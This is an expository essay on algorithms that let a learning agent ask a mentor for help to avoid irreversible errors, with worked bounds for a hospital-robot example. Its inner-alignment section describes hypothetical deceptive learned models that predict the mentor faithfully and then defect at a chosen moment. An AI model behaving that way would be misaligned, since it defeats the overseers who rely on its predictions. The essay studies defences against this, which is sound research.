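Theorem 6 puts the pieces together. It sets the number of checks to k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and the threshold to ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Up to constant factors, the results for a class of VC dimension d are

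additive regret ≤ L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

expected queries ≤ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ)

If the Littlestone dimension is finite, d is that dimension and the 1/σ terms disappear. In both cases, the total regret and the share of steps with a query go to zero as T grows, though very slowly if n is large. These bounds are for two actions, and with more they grow in proportion to the number of actions.

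### Numbers for the cutoff policies

For the brightness example, n = 1, d = 1 and D = 1. If the states come from the uniform distribution, σ = 1. Theorem 6 then gives k = T^(3/4) and ε = T^(−1/2). With every unspecified constant set to 1, the number of mistakes is (T/k) · (log k + 1), and the number of queries is k + 2/ε plus the number of mistakes. The last column is for the longer run, with a smaller threshold than the theorem uses.

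| | Short run | Long run | Long run, smaller ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps (T) | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Random checks (k) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Familiarity threshold (ε) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Mistakes by the learner | about 79 | about 1,480 | about 1,480 |
| Total loss, at most | 0.79 L | 0.15 L | 0.0015 L |
| Queries | about 1,280 | about 1,020,000 | about 3,000,000 |
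| Share of steps with a query | 13% | 1% | 3% |

The guarantee is weak for short runs. If L = 1, the robot's chance of avoiding a fall could be 79 percentage points below the technician's, even after more than a thousand calls. A run ten thousand times as long lowers this limit to 15 points. The factor T^(−1/4) shrinks tenfold, but the logarithm nearly doubles.

The constants in the published proof weaken the guarantee further. They raise the first two loss bounds to roughly 2 L and 0.3 L, and the first is useless to the hospital if L is 0.5 or more.

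However, the bound overestimates the loss for policies this simple. It assumes a loss of Lε for every mistake, but a wrong turn in a corridor whose brightness differs from the technician's cutoff by x loses at most L · x, because the corridors where she gives the other answer begin at the cutoff. After 1,000 checks, the learner has almost all its weight on cutoffs within a few thousandths of hers, so its late mistakes happen near her cutoff and do little harm. A rough calculation gives an expected total loss of about 0.1 L for the short run, compared with the bound of 0.79 L.

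The last column shows that the theorem's threshold isn't the best choice in one dimension. Random checks account for nearly all the queries in the long run, so a much finer distance test would cut the loss bound a hundredfold while raising the share of queries only from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. But the robot would then have to measure brightness to about one part in a million, which no corridor camera can do.

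### The earlier algorithm, based on Hedge

Plaut and colleagues' paper on avoiding catastrophe, first released in 2024 and published in 2025, already had the distance test. Its learner was a variant of *Hedge*, a standard method that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1997. Hedge keeps a weight for every policy on a list and picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights. The variant updates the weights only after random queries. Their later paper, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, allows any learner with a suitable limit on its mistakes. Its example learner also uses weights.

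The earlier bounds are a regret of about T^(−1/(2n+1)) and about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) queries. The newer paper's regret bound shrinks more slowly only because its theorem is stated for fewer queries. For a fair comparison, the table gives the newer algorithm as many queries as the older one, in one dimension and over a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms and setting L to 1.

| | Regret | Queries | Regret at T = 1,000,000 | Queries at T = 1,000,000 |
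|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 theorem | T^(−1/3) | T^(5/6) | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2026 theorem | T^(−1/4) | T^(3/4) | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 2026 algorithm with the 2025 number of queries | T^(−2/3) | T^(5/6) | 0.0001 | 100,000 |

With the same number of queries, the newer regret bound is a hundred times lower. A factor of ten comes from the familiarity threshold, which the 2025 theorem fixes at 0.0001 for this run. The newer algorithm can set the threshold separately, and with this many queries it can use 0.00001. The other factor of ten comes from the limit on mistakes, which is proportional to 1/p² in the earlier result and 1/p in the later one, where p is the probability of a random check. When p is 0.1, the limits are about 100 and 10 mistakes.

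The later analysis makes better use of the assumption that the policy class contains the mentor's policy. In a run of 10,000 steps, the 2025 Hedge learner cuts a policy's weight by about 3 per cent when a check shows the policy to be wrong. A small cut makes sense if even the best policy in the class sometimes errs. But if the class contains the technician's own policy, a wrong answer is strong evidence against a policy, so the later learner cuts its weight by 63 per cent.

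The earlier paper also contains a different algorithm for states that are a single number, which an adversary may choose freely. It needs no learner and no random checks. The robot divides the range of brightness into short intervals, asks once in each, and reuses the answer for the rest of that interval. After using an interval many times, the robot splits it in half and makes sure it has an answer for each half. An adversary who keeps presenting corridors near the cutoff forces the robot to use ever shorter intervals there, and the possible loss per mistake halves with each split.

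For the cutoff policies and 100 million steps, suppose the robot starts with 200,000 intervals and splits each after 500 uses. The theorem then limits the queries to 1 per cent of the steps and the loss to 0.01 L, compared with 0.15 L for the general method at about the same share of queries. The interval method can also be used without knowing the policy class, although its loss grows with the number of times the technician's answer changes across the range. However, it works only in one dimension, and a hospital basement can't be described with one number.

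### What the algorithm takes for granted

Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm is "not ready for practical usage", and one reason is the amount of computation it needs. The learner can't give a weight to each of infinitely many policies, so it needs a *cover*, a finite list with a close substitute for every policy in the class. A substitute is close if it differs from the original policy with a probability of at most 1/T under the baseline distribution. For cutoffs, 10,000 evenly spaced values are enough in a run of 10,000 steps. In general, the proof guarantees only that a list of at most (41T)^d policies exists. For a VC dimension of 3 and the same number of steps, this is about 7 × 10¹⁶ policies, and the example learner consults every policy on its list at each step. Some methods avoid writing out the list, but Plaut and colleagues leave them to future work.

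The list also has to come from the right class. Suppose every policy in the class disagrees with the technician at 2 per cent of the junctions. The learner then keeps making mistakes however many lessons it gets, and the bound on the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T. The distance test still limits the loss from each mistake, but with the thresholds of Theorem 6, the bound on total loss rises with T instead of going to zero.

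Another assumption is full observability, meaning that the state contains everything that matters to the choice. If the technician avoids wet floors but the robot's camera can't detect them, a wet corridor and a dry one can be at distance zero from each other and need opposite turns. Once the technician has answered in one, the robot treats the other as familiar, however small ε is.

The algorithm also depends on exact distances. Underestimating every distance by up to a factor of three would do limited harm: the loss from a mistake could reach 3Lε, and the loss bound would triple. Plaut and colleagues compare the requirement to a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which scores how unlike the earlier data a new input is, and call building one a major open problem. A real detector may occasionally rate an entirely new state as familiar. The bound Lε does not apply to that step, so a single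 mistake there can be fatal.

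## Earning reward when errors cannot be undone

The distance test protects the robot's chance of finishing its run, but a hospital also wants its supplies delivered, and a parked robot stays safe without delivering any. Plaut and colleagues prove that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in MDPs with irreversible errors and infinitely many states. They know of no earlier proof of this. The proof needs an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in every environment that meets the assumptions, whatever counts as a catastrophe, because staying safe in just one environment does not generally bring reward there.

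### Why parking fails

The bound on the robot's additive regret holds simultaneously for all payoffs that satisfy local generalization, so it still holds if we choose among those payoffs after watching the robot.

Suppose the technician would turn left at the first junction, which always leads to the ward corridor. Suppose also that the payoff of an action at that step is the probability that it leads to the ward corridor, and that all later payoffs are 1. The technician's payoff at that step is 1 and the parked robot's is 0, so parking adds 1 to the regret. An algorithm whose regret is at most 0.05 for all admissible payoffs therefore parks there with probability at most 5 per cent.

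Mathematically, any set of next states can count as "safe", including the ward corridor, even though missing it would not be a catastrophe. To keep its regret low for every such choice, the robot has to be about as likely as the technician to move into any given set of states. If it goes where she would go and acts as she would act there, it also earns about as much reward as she would.

### Worse states and worse actions

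To turn this into a proof, Plaut and colleagues go back to the two robots, the technician's in states uₜ and the self-steering one in states sₜ. They add and subtract the reward that the technician's actions would earn in the second robot's states, which splits the regret against the mentor's states into two parts:

state-based regret = expected value of [ Σ r(uₜ, m(uₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, m(sₜ)) ]

action-based regret = expected value of [ Σ r(sₜ, m(sₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

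*State-based regret* is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor. *Action-based regret*, the formula that gives an agent in Hell a perfect score, is the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the states the agent has reached.

Suppose that at step 400 of 1,000 the robot takes a turn that earns 0.2 less than the one the technician would take. The turn leads through a one-way door into a wing where even the technician would earn 0.5 less per step. If the robot makes no other mistake, its action-based regret is 0.2 and its state-based regret is 600 × 0.5 = 300.

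The action-based part is easy to limit. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a wrong action loses at most 1 at the moment the robot takes it, and the learner's guarantee already limits the number of wrong actions.

### How far the two robots can drift apart

For the state-based part, let Δₜ be the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the probability that the technician's robot is in the set at step t and the probability that the other robot is. Both start in the same place, so Δ₁ = 0. After that,

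Δₜ₊₁ ≤ Δₜ + αₜ

Here αₜ measures how differently the technician's action and the robot's own would change the robot's next state, starting from its current one. It is the largest amount, over all sets of next states, by which her action is more likely than the robot's to lead into the set. If both robots followed her policy from step t on, the difference between them could not grow, so only the robot's own choices add to it.

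If the payoff of an action at each step is its probability of leading into the set of next states with the largest difference, then the robot's additive regret is exactly the sum of the αₜ. The distance test limits this kind of regret. If the algorithm guarantees an additive regret of at most B for all admissible payoffs, then Δₜ is at most B at every step of the run.

For example, if each αₜ is at most one in a million, then after 10,000 steps the two robots' chances of being in any set of states differ by at most 0.01. Being in worse states then lowers the robot's expected reward by at most 0.01 per step, or 100 out of a possible 10,000 over the run. In general, the state-based regret is at most T · B.

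The proof assumes the worst case, a loss of 1 at every step after the two robots diverge, so it doesn't matter whether the robot can find its way back. Because of this assumption, B has to go to zero as T grows. If B stayed at 0.1, the robot could lose a tenth of the possible reward however long the run.

Three theorems record the result. By Theorem 8, regret is at most (T + 1) · B if the reward also satisfies local generalization. Theorem 9 drops that condition and gives a limit of T · B plus the number of mistakes. Theorem 10 applies this to the algorithm with the distance test. Up to constants, and with the same number of queries as before,

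regret against the mentor's states ≤ L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

The earlier class of 1,024 policies allows a calculation without unspecified constants. Let n = 1 and L = 1.

| Steps (T) | Mistakes, at most | B | Limit on lost reward, as a share of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | over 100% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

The agent has to know T here too, even though the total lost reward is allowed to grow, because an early irreversible error loses the reward from the rest of the run.

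The proof also has a consequence for agents that people hope will surpass their mentors. The limit in Theorem 9 holds for every reward function r with values between 0 and 1, so it also holds for 1 − r. An agent that beat the mentor by a wide margin on r would fall short by the same margin on 1 − r. The algorithm therefore can't do much better than the mentor either. (By contrast, Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, allows the agent to outdo a safe but mediocre mentor when there are finitely many states.)

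### A stronger form of local generalization

The payoffs in the proof are probabilities of reaching sets of states, so local generalization now has to hold for the robot's movements. Write P(s, a) for the distribution of the next state after action a in state s. Plaut and colleagues require

‖P(s, m(s)) − P(s, m(s′))‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

where the left side is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of states.

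This is a much stronger requirement than local generalization for survival, which only needed both turns to be about equally safe near the point where the technician switches from left to right. Here both turns must lead to nearly the same next states with nearly the same probabilities. Suppose a crate stands in the middle of a corridor, and the technician passes it on whichever side the robot is already closer to. Near the midline both sides are safe, but if the robot moves precisely and its state includes its position, passing on the left and passing on the right lead to entirely different states. The total variation distance between the next-state distributions is then 1 however close the starting positions are, so no finite L is enough.

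Adding a number for the side on which the technician passes can fix this, as an extra number did for the 3 mm spot, but the encoding then already contains what the robot was supposed to learn from her. Random movement also helps, since a robot that slides on a wet floor may end up on either side whichever way it steers. The theorem applies to precise machines among obstacles only if the encoding is unusually helpful.

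### The price of dimension

The exponent (2n+1)/(2n+2) applies to both lost reward and queries. For a million steps, before constants, it gives these figures:

| Numbers in the state (n) | Query term at T = 1,000,000 | Share of steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 31,600 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 10 | about 534,000 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | about 934,000 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

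At ten steps a second, 10²² steps take more than two thousand times the age of the universe. Even a camera image of 10 by 10 grey pixels has n = 100. For that n and a million steps, the theorem sets the familiarity threshold at about 0.87. If each pixel is an independent random number between 0 and 1, two images are typically about 4.1 apart, so nearly every image looks unfamiliar and the robot asks for help at nearly every step.

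Choosing ε and k to balance the two bounds lowers the exponent to 2n/(2n+1), which helps little when n is large. The query term falls from 31,600 to 10,000 for n = 1, but only from 534,000 to 518,000 for n = 10.

Real images are less varied than random pixels, and only states that occur count in the packing argument. If the images from a basement vary in three independent ways, the number of mutually distant images grows as it would for n = 3, where the query term is about 178,000. Whoever sets the threshold would still have to know that three is the right number.

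Irreversible errors don't seem to be why these bounds are so slow. Ortner and Ryabko (2013), in *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, obtained the same exponent for an agent that learns by trial and error without a mentor. They assume that the best achievable average reward is the same from every starting state, which rules out Hell, and that rewards and movements change gradually between nearby states.

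Their algorithm cuts each of the n coordinates into m pieces and treats all states in the same cell as one. It then acts as if the environment were the most favourable one that fits its data so far. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret is

mⁿ · √T + T/m

Using more pieces reduces the loss from lumping different states together but leaves more cells to learn about. The best balance is m = T^(1/(2n+2)), which gives the familiar exponent. With a million steps, that is about 32 pieces per coordinate for n = 1 and fewer than two for n = 10. The matching exponents don't prove that such slow learning is unavoidable, since Ortner and Ryabko's lower bound is only of order √T, or about 1,000 for a million steps.

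### Starting from recordings

The agent in the theorem starts with no data and learns only from queries. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving it some recorded data to start with. They expect this would remove the need to cover the whole space with queries and could significantly improve the bounds.

Recordings of the technician's own runs could fill the robot's store of answers before it starts, and could also rule out policies. Suppose the class consists of 1,024 evenly spaced brightness cutoffs, and the recordings show her turning right at 0.28 and left at 0.33. Only about 51 cutoffs remain, and a learner that follows the majority makes at most 5 further mistakes instead of 10. The third reduction also suggests that her runs are the right ones to record, because a robot with a small B mostly visits states that she would visit. But the distance test still needs as many answers as before,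 which in ten dimensions would be a great many, and recordings only make them easier to collect.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, combine recordings of an expert with queries to her, but for an agent that can start over after each episode. Their algorithm first discards every policy that contradicts a recording. It then repeatedly runs its current policy, picks one state from the run at random, and asks the expert what she would have done there. Li and Zhang prove that the result is not much worse than using either source alone, and construct an example where the combination needs less of the expert's effort than either. On several simulated movement tasks with 1,000 steps per episode, a version that used only queries matched or beat plain copying of recordings while using half as many expert answers.

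If the basement had a stairwell, this robot would fall before it learned the right turn. Permanent mistakes also weaken the argument for queries. Li and Zhang find that queries are better value than recordings if the cost of a query, measured in recorded actions, is well below a ratio. This ratio is the total reward of an episode divided by the most reward that one mistake can lose when the expert takes over afterwards. If one mistake can lose the whole episode's reward, the ratio is 1. They assume that a query costs at least as much as a recorded action, so in that case the condition cannot be met.

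*Ask to Learn* (2026) also starts from recorded runs and then lets the learner query a collaborator, in environments with finitely many states and a fixed number of steps. In this setting, even unlimited queries can fail to teach the learner anything about some actions beyond what it learned from the recordings. Plaut and colleagues hope for a better bound for an agent that never gets a reset, but neither paper provides one.

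### Asking for a trial run instead of an answer

The earlier paper *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019) gets reward guarantees despite traps by using a different kind of help. Before committing to a policy, the learner can request a *rollout*, a trial run of that policy from its current state. The robot could request a trial of continuing to turn right, and learn about the stairwell from the result.

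In a large class of environments with traps, the learner's "active regret" grows no faster than √T, and the learner needs on the order of log T steps of rollouts. When T is a million, these are about 1,000 and 14, ignoring constants, far below the 31,600 that Theorem 10 gives for both regret and queries in one dimension. Maillard and colleagues also report that their algorithm outperformed two standard trial-and-error methods in small grid worlds.

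However, the set of states has to be finite, and Plaut and colleagues point out that the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. Dividing each of ten coordinates into ten levels gives ten billion states. The bound also contains a quantity that depends on the environment, whereas Theorem 10 covers the worst case under its assumptions.

Which of the two kinds of help to use depends on what the hospital has. A rollout doesn't require anyone to know the right turn, but it does require a way to test possible turns, such as an accurate simulator or a supply of spare robots. A technician who knows the building can answer a query without either.

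## Asking when plausible models disagree

At the last of the six junctions in the brightness example, where the brightness was 0.303, the distance test let the robot turn right without asking, which was wrong. The technician's earlier answers showed only that her cutoff was between 0.296 and 0.618, so either turn could have been correct. At a brightness of 0.9, the same test would have made the robot ask, although every cutoff that fits her answers means turning left there.

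A different rule gets both junctions right. The robot keeps every candidate policy that agrees with the technician's answers so far. It acts alone where the remaining policies all give the same turn, and asks where they differ. This rule doesn't require distances or local generalization, but the technician's own policy must be among the candidates.

For cutoffs, the robot asks only if the current corridor is closer to the technician's cutoff than any earlier corridor on the same side. If brightness is uniformly random, the chance of this at step t is at most 2/t. The robot therefore makes fewer than 20 queries on average in 10,000 steps, and it never makes a wrong turn. The estimates for the distance test were about 1,280 queries and 79 mistakes.

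### Learning without a single mistake

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gave a general definition of this kind of learning, abbreviated KWIK. An adversary picks the true function from a class the learner knows in advance, then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or replies "I don't know", and it sees the correct output only after an "I don't know". The run fails if any prediction is off by more than a set tolerance. The learner must keep the probability of failure below a chosen δ and the number of "I don't know" replies below a fixed limit.

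For a finite class of deterministic hypotheses that includes the true one, and without noise, the simplest method is to list all the hypotheses and cross out those that an answer contradicts. The learner predicts when all the remaining hypotheses agree and asks when they don't. It never errs, because the true hypothesis always remains. Each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with 8 hypotheses the learner asks at most 7 times.

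Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two people are. With 10 patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, so an owner who memorized the result for each group might have to say "I don't know" 1,024 times. But there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so an owner who rules out the pairs that each result contradicts has to say it at most 89 times.

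Avoiding all mistakes can require many queries. In the earlier class of 1,024 policies, a learner that followed the majority made at most 10 mistakes. A learner that asks at every disagreement may need 1,023 queries, since each answer might eliminate only one policy. Li and colleagues point out that the gap between mistakes and queries can be exponential. For rules of the form "yes if all of these conditions hold", with the conditions drawn from a list of n, a learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that must never err can need on the order of 2^(n/2) queries. For n = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million queries.

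The rule is consistent with the earlier impossibility results. In the example where the technician turns left in only one of 1,000 sections, a robot that asks at every disagreement is certain to survive, but it may have to ask in 999 of them. If the number of sections stays fixed, the share of steps on which it asks still goes to zero as runs get longer. In the impossibility proof, that share doesn't go to zero because the number of sections grows with T.

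Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison's *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* combines a teacher's demonstrations with the agent's own exploration, using a compromise between KWIK and learning with a limited number of mistakes.

The robot needs even more queries when the answers are noisy, because one answer no longer eliminates a hypothesis. Suppose the technician turns left at a junction with some fixed probability, and the robot has to learn this probability to within 0.1 with at most a 5 per cent chance of failure. *Knows What It Knows* gives a bound of ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) queries, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. That is about 185 queries here, and about 18,400 if the permitted error is 0.01.

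### How an agent can outdo its mentor

The methods so far treat the mentor's action as the correct one. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, where a query is called "delegation", the mentor's action serves mainly as evidence of what is safe, and the agent learns from its own rewards what is good. The agent starts with N equally probable hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes how the environment responds to actions and how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state.

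The mentor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- She never takes an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run. Such an action leads into a trap.
- She takes one of the best long-run actions with a probability above some number q.

The mentor may otherwise choose badly. If there are no traps and only two possible actions, even a mentor who chooses by tossing a coin qualifies, for any q below one half.

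The algorithm is a variant of *posterior sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Kosoy adds a subroutine that checks each action first:

1. At the start of each interval, the agent samples a hypothesis and uses the best policy for it.
2. It takes the next action from this policy if every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor a nonzero chance of taking that action.
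3. If any remaining hypothesis rules the action out for the mentor, the agent delegates.
4. It updates the probabilities of the hypotheses and discards any that fall below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is using, it takes only actions that pass the check for the rest of the interval, and delegates when no action passes. The intervals involve no resets.

An action that passes the check is safe as long as the true hypothesis remains, because the mentor has some chance of taking that action under the true hypothesis, and she never enters traps. The number of delegations is also limited. When the agent delegates because hypotheses disagree about its next action, the sampled hypothesis has a probability of at least η, and under it the mentor has a chance above q of taking that action. Under some other hypothesis, also with a probability of at least η, she has no chance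 of taking it. Her choice therefore gives the agent information about which hypothesis is true, on average at least about ηq. The agent's initial uncertainty over N hypotheses is ln N, so it delegates at most about ln N/(ηq) times. With 8 hypotheses, η = 0.01 and q = 0.1, this is about 2,080 times, leaving out a constant, and the chance that the agent ever discards the true hypothesis is at most 7 per cent.

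Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy and discounts later rewards, so that a reward n steps ahead counts for γⁿ of its value. With 1/(1 − γ) as T, total regret is of order T^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order T^(1/4). For a T of 100 million, that is a loss of 1 per cent of the reward and about 100 delegations. But the factors that depend on N, q and the number of actions are large. With 8 hypotheses, two actions and q = 0.1, they raise these figures to about 50 per cent and 25,000, even with the most favourable value for the remaining quantity in the bound and with unspecified constants set to 1. The proof covers only finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and it requires γ to be fixed before the run.

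The agent can learn to outperform its mentor. Suppose a junction has one exit to the stairwell, one to a long route worth 0.5 and one to a short route worth 1. The technician never takes the stairwell exit. Out of habit, she takes the long route nine times in ten and the short route otherwise, so she earns 0.55 on average, as does a robot that always delegates. Kosoy's robot learns that the short route is safe by seeing her take it occasionally, and learns from the reward that it is better. The robot can then take the short route every time, and its average approaches 1.

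An agent that copies its mentor without observing any reward can't do this. But Kosoy's agent is also limited by its mentor. If the mentor never takes the best exit, she violates the second condition and the guarantee no longer applies.

In the inverse variant, only the mentor knows the reward, so the agent must infer it from her choices. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that she chooses better actions more often, and that actions with large losses are exponentially unlikely. A discussion under the essay gives an example with three actions: one leads into a trap, one earns 0 and one earns 1. The mentor almost never enters the trap, but she takes the action worth 1 only slightly more often than the one worth 0, so on her own she earns about half the possible reward. The agent delegates on the order of T^(2/3) times, which is about 10,000 when T is a million. It then always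 takes the action she took most often, and earns nearly all the possible reward.

This variant allows a countable infinity of hypotheses and environments that are not MDPs, but the mentor must become more careful as T grows. According to the essay, she must also in some sense "know" the true environment. If she has only beliefs about it, the agent can at best do as well as her beliefs allow.

*New paper* (2019), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, mentions two extensions that the published paper leaves out. One protects the reward and the mentor's advice from tampering. The other lets the agent mitigate catastrophes that the mentor could not mitigate alone.

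### Giving each action its lowest plausible probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) returns to an agent that only imitates its mentor. The agent observes no reward, and the environment never resets. The mentor's actions may be random and may depend on everything that has happened so far. The only assumption about her is that her policy belongs to a known, countable list of models. Each model has a *prior weight*, its probability before any data, and the agent updates these weights whenever the mentor acts.

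The agent first ranks all models by current weight and keeps the leading ones, meaning each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and α = 0.05, the agent keeps the first three and drops the fourth, because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1.

For each action, the agent then takes the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. These minimums may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks with the probability left over. Suppose there are two leading models:

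| | Left | Right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the technician | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Second model of the technician | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| What the robot does | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If both models gave left and right a probability of 0.5 each, the robot would never ask here, because the models would agree about how unpredictable the technician is. If one model were certain of left and the other of right, the robot would always ask, as a KWIK learner does.

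If the true model is among the leading ones, the robot never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the technician would. Queries raise the total probability slightly, because she may choose the same action when asked. If her true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the robot goes right by itself with probability 0.3 and asks her with probability 0.2. The total probability of going right is then 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is 1.2 times hers. With a query probability of θ, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under her control.

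For the whole run, Cohen and colleagues first bound the query probabilities θₜ:

expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ s, where s = A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Here A is the number of actions and w is the prior weight of the true model. The sum runs over infinitely many steps, so queries must become rarer, though they may never stop. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model is among the leading models at every step.

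The main theorem covers any event that depends on the first t steps, as long as the surroundings and the mentor respond in the same way to an action whoever chose it. If the event would have probability p with the mentor always in control, then the probability that it happens with the robot in control, while the true model stays among the leading ones, is at most

t² · s / (27 · (ln y − ln ln(1 + y))³), where y = (t² · s / 27p)^(1/3)

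This bound goes to zero as p does, but only as fast as the cube of a logarithm grows. For 1,024 equally weighted models, two actions and α = 0.00001, the true model has about a 99 per cent probability of staying among the leading ones, and s is about 5 × 10¹⁹. If the run is shorter than about s steps, the first theorem can't rule out a query at every step. For a run of only 1,000 steps, the event bound is below 1 only if p is less than about one in 10 to the power of 160 million.

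In a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, the algorithm does far better than its theoretical limit. The mentor works for a travel agency with three clients and gives four yes-or-no specifications for each restaurant a client needs. For each client and specification, she says "yes" with a probability of one third, two thirds or 1, which makes 3¹² = 531,441 possible models. A client quits once the restaurants they get clearly show that the specifications are being chosen with the wrong probabilities. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the algorithm asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or on 1.5 per cent of the steps, and no client quit. The theoretical limit on the sum of cubes in this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Cohen and colleagues call the limit's poor dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether it can be improved.

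### A trap the mentor enters once in a billion times

Suppose the technician has a one-in-a-billion chance of misreading the image at a junction and sending the robot into the stairwell. Kosoy's check tests only whether her probability of choosing an exit is zero, so the stairwell exit passes if every remaining hypothesis gives her at least a tiny chance of choosing it. If the sampled hypothesis also describes that exit as the best route, the robot takes it with certainty. The robot can therefore be almost certain to make a mistake that the technician would make once in a billion times.

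This objection to the delegative algorithm came up in an online discussion of the imitation paper, and Kosoy accepted it. The 2019 proof assumes that the mentor has exactly zero probability of taking an unsafe action. Kosoy replied that the result extends easily to a mentor who takes unsafe actions with a small probability, far below q. But reaching the best regret bound then requires knowing both that probability and q. The inverse variant already allows small probabilities of unsafe actions, though Kosoy had not worked out a bound on the ratio between the agent's risk and the mentor's.

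Under the minimum rule, while the true model is among the leading ones, the robot's chance of entering the stairwell at any step is at most twice the technician's, counting queries. Over 10,000 such junctions, this adds up to at most 2 in 100,000. Choosing α requires only an estimate of the true model's prior weight, not knowledge of how likely she is to enter each trap. However, with α at 0.00001, the chance that the true model drops out is about 1 per cent, far more than the risk from the trap. Reducing this chance to one in a million requires an α ten thousand times smaller, which raises the query bound by a factor of 10¹².

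Kosoy attributed the difference to the agents' goals. An imitator only has to do as well as the mentor. The delegative agent aims for nearly the best possible reward, which the mentor may never earn, so it needs stronger assumptions about her.

### One query for every bad model

Cohen and colleagues presented their result to AI safety researchers in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is that a learned model may itself pursue a goal. Such a model could predict the technician correctly for years, then make one wrong prediction when that serves its goal. If the true model is also among the leading models, their predictions differ at that moment, so the robot asks for help.

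A commenter objected that this could take far too many queries. Suppose there are N models, one of them true, and N dangerous decisions. Each false model may raise a false alarm at a decision where no other model does. At one remaining decision, all the false models make the same catastrophic prediction. The robot can't tell these decisions apart, so it has to ask at every one. The number of queries then grows in proportion to 1/w. If specifying the true model takes 100 bits more than specifying an effective deceptive one, there could be about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, deceptive models.

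The paper's side accepted that the worst case is at least this bad, and that the proven bound is worse. But it disputed that the worst case is realistic, arguing that most false models would make a mistake early on, so the first answers would eliminate large fractions of them. The paper suggests starting with several consecutive queries for the same reason. If each answer rules out half the remaining models, ten answers reduce 1,024 models to one. If each model errs only once, at a different moment from the others, they are eliminated one at a time. The critic answered that the theorem then doesn't cover the step on which safety mostly depends, and that a competent deceptive model would not make early mistakes. Neither side proved how such models are distributed, so the practical number of queries remains open.

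Another comment sketched a rule that needs fewer queries, for deterministic models and two actions. It assumes that the dangerous models have a small total prior weight. The robot adds up the weight of the remaining models that support each action. It acts if one action leads by more than the dangerous models could account for, or if no remaining model supports the other action, and asks otherwise. With 1,024 equally weighted policies, of which at most 8 are dangerous, this takes at most 17 queries instead of 1,023. However, the robot may copy a harmless model's mistake, and the sketch assumes that no mixture of harmless models leads to disaster.

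### When the true model is missing

All these guarantees require the list to include the truth, or the mentor's true policy. Suppose the robot's list contains only brightness cutoffs, but the technician turns right again above 0.95, where the light comes from a glass door to the loading ramp. After a few answers, all the remaining cutoffs give "left" at 0.97. The robot turns left without asking and rolls down the ramp. The distance test would have made it ask, since no stored answer was within 0.01.

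If the robot had asked at 0.97, the answer "right" would have contradicted every cutoff and shown that the list was wrong. But it asks only where its models disagree, so it can miss an error they all share. Li and colleagues require a KWIK learner to limit its queries even when the true function is outside the class, but not to be accurate in that case. They left open how to adapt the framework. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) calls the requirement that the true function be in the class a major limitation. Occasional random checks, as in the algorithm with the distance test, would eventually reveal a shared error, though perhaps only after the robot had reached the ramp.

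One remedy is to make the list very large. Cohen and colleagues suggest using all programs that run in linear time, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of length. The list is then much more likely to contain a good description of the technician, but a 1,000-bit program has a prior weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Since α must be smaller still, the bound on the sum of cubes exceeds 10¹²⁰⁰. They acknowledge that assuming a perfect model of the mentor is often unrealistic, and consider it plausible that a close approximation would be enough if the bad events are also unlikely under it, but they have not proved this.

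### The cost of keeping every model

After each answer, the agent has to update the weight of every model on its list. This is manageable for the travel agency because the twelve specifications are independent, so the imitator can store three probabilities for each, or 36 numbers in all, instead of 531,441. A technician's habits don't generally separate into independent parts like this. Kosoy's agent also has to work out the best policy for the hypotheses it samples and check its proposed action against all the hypotheses that remain.

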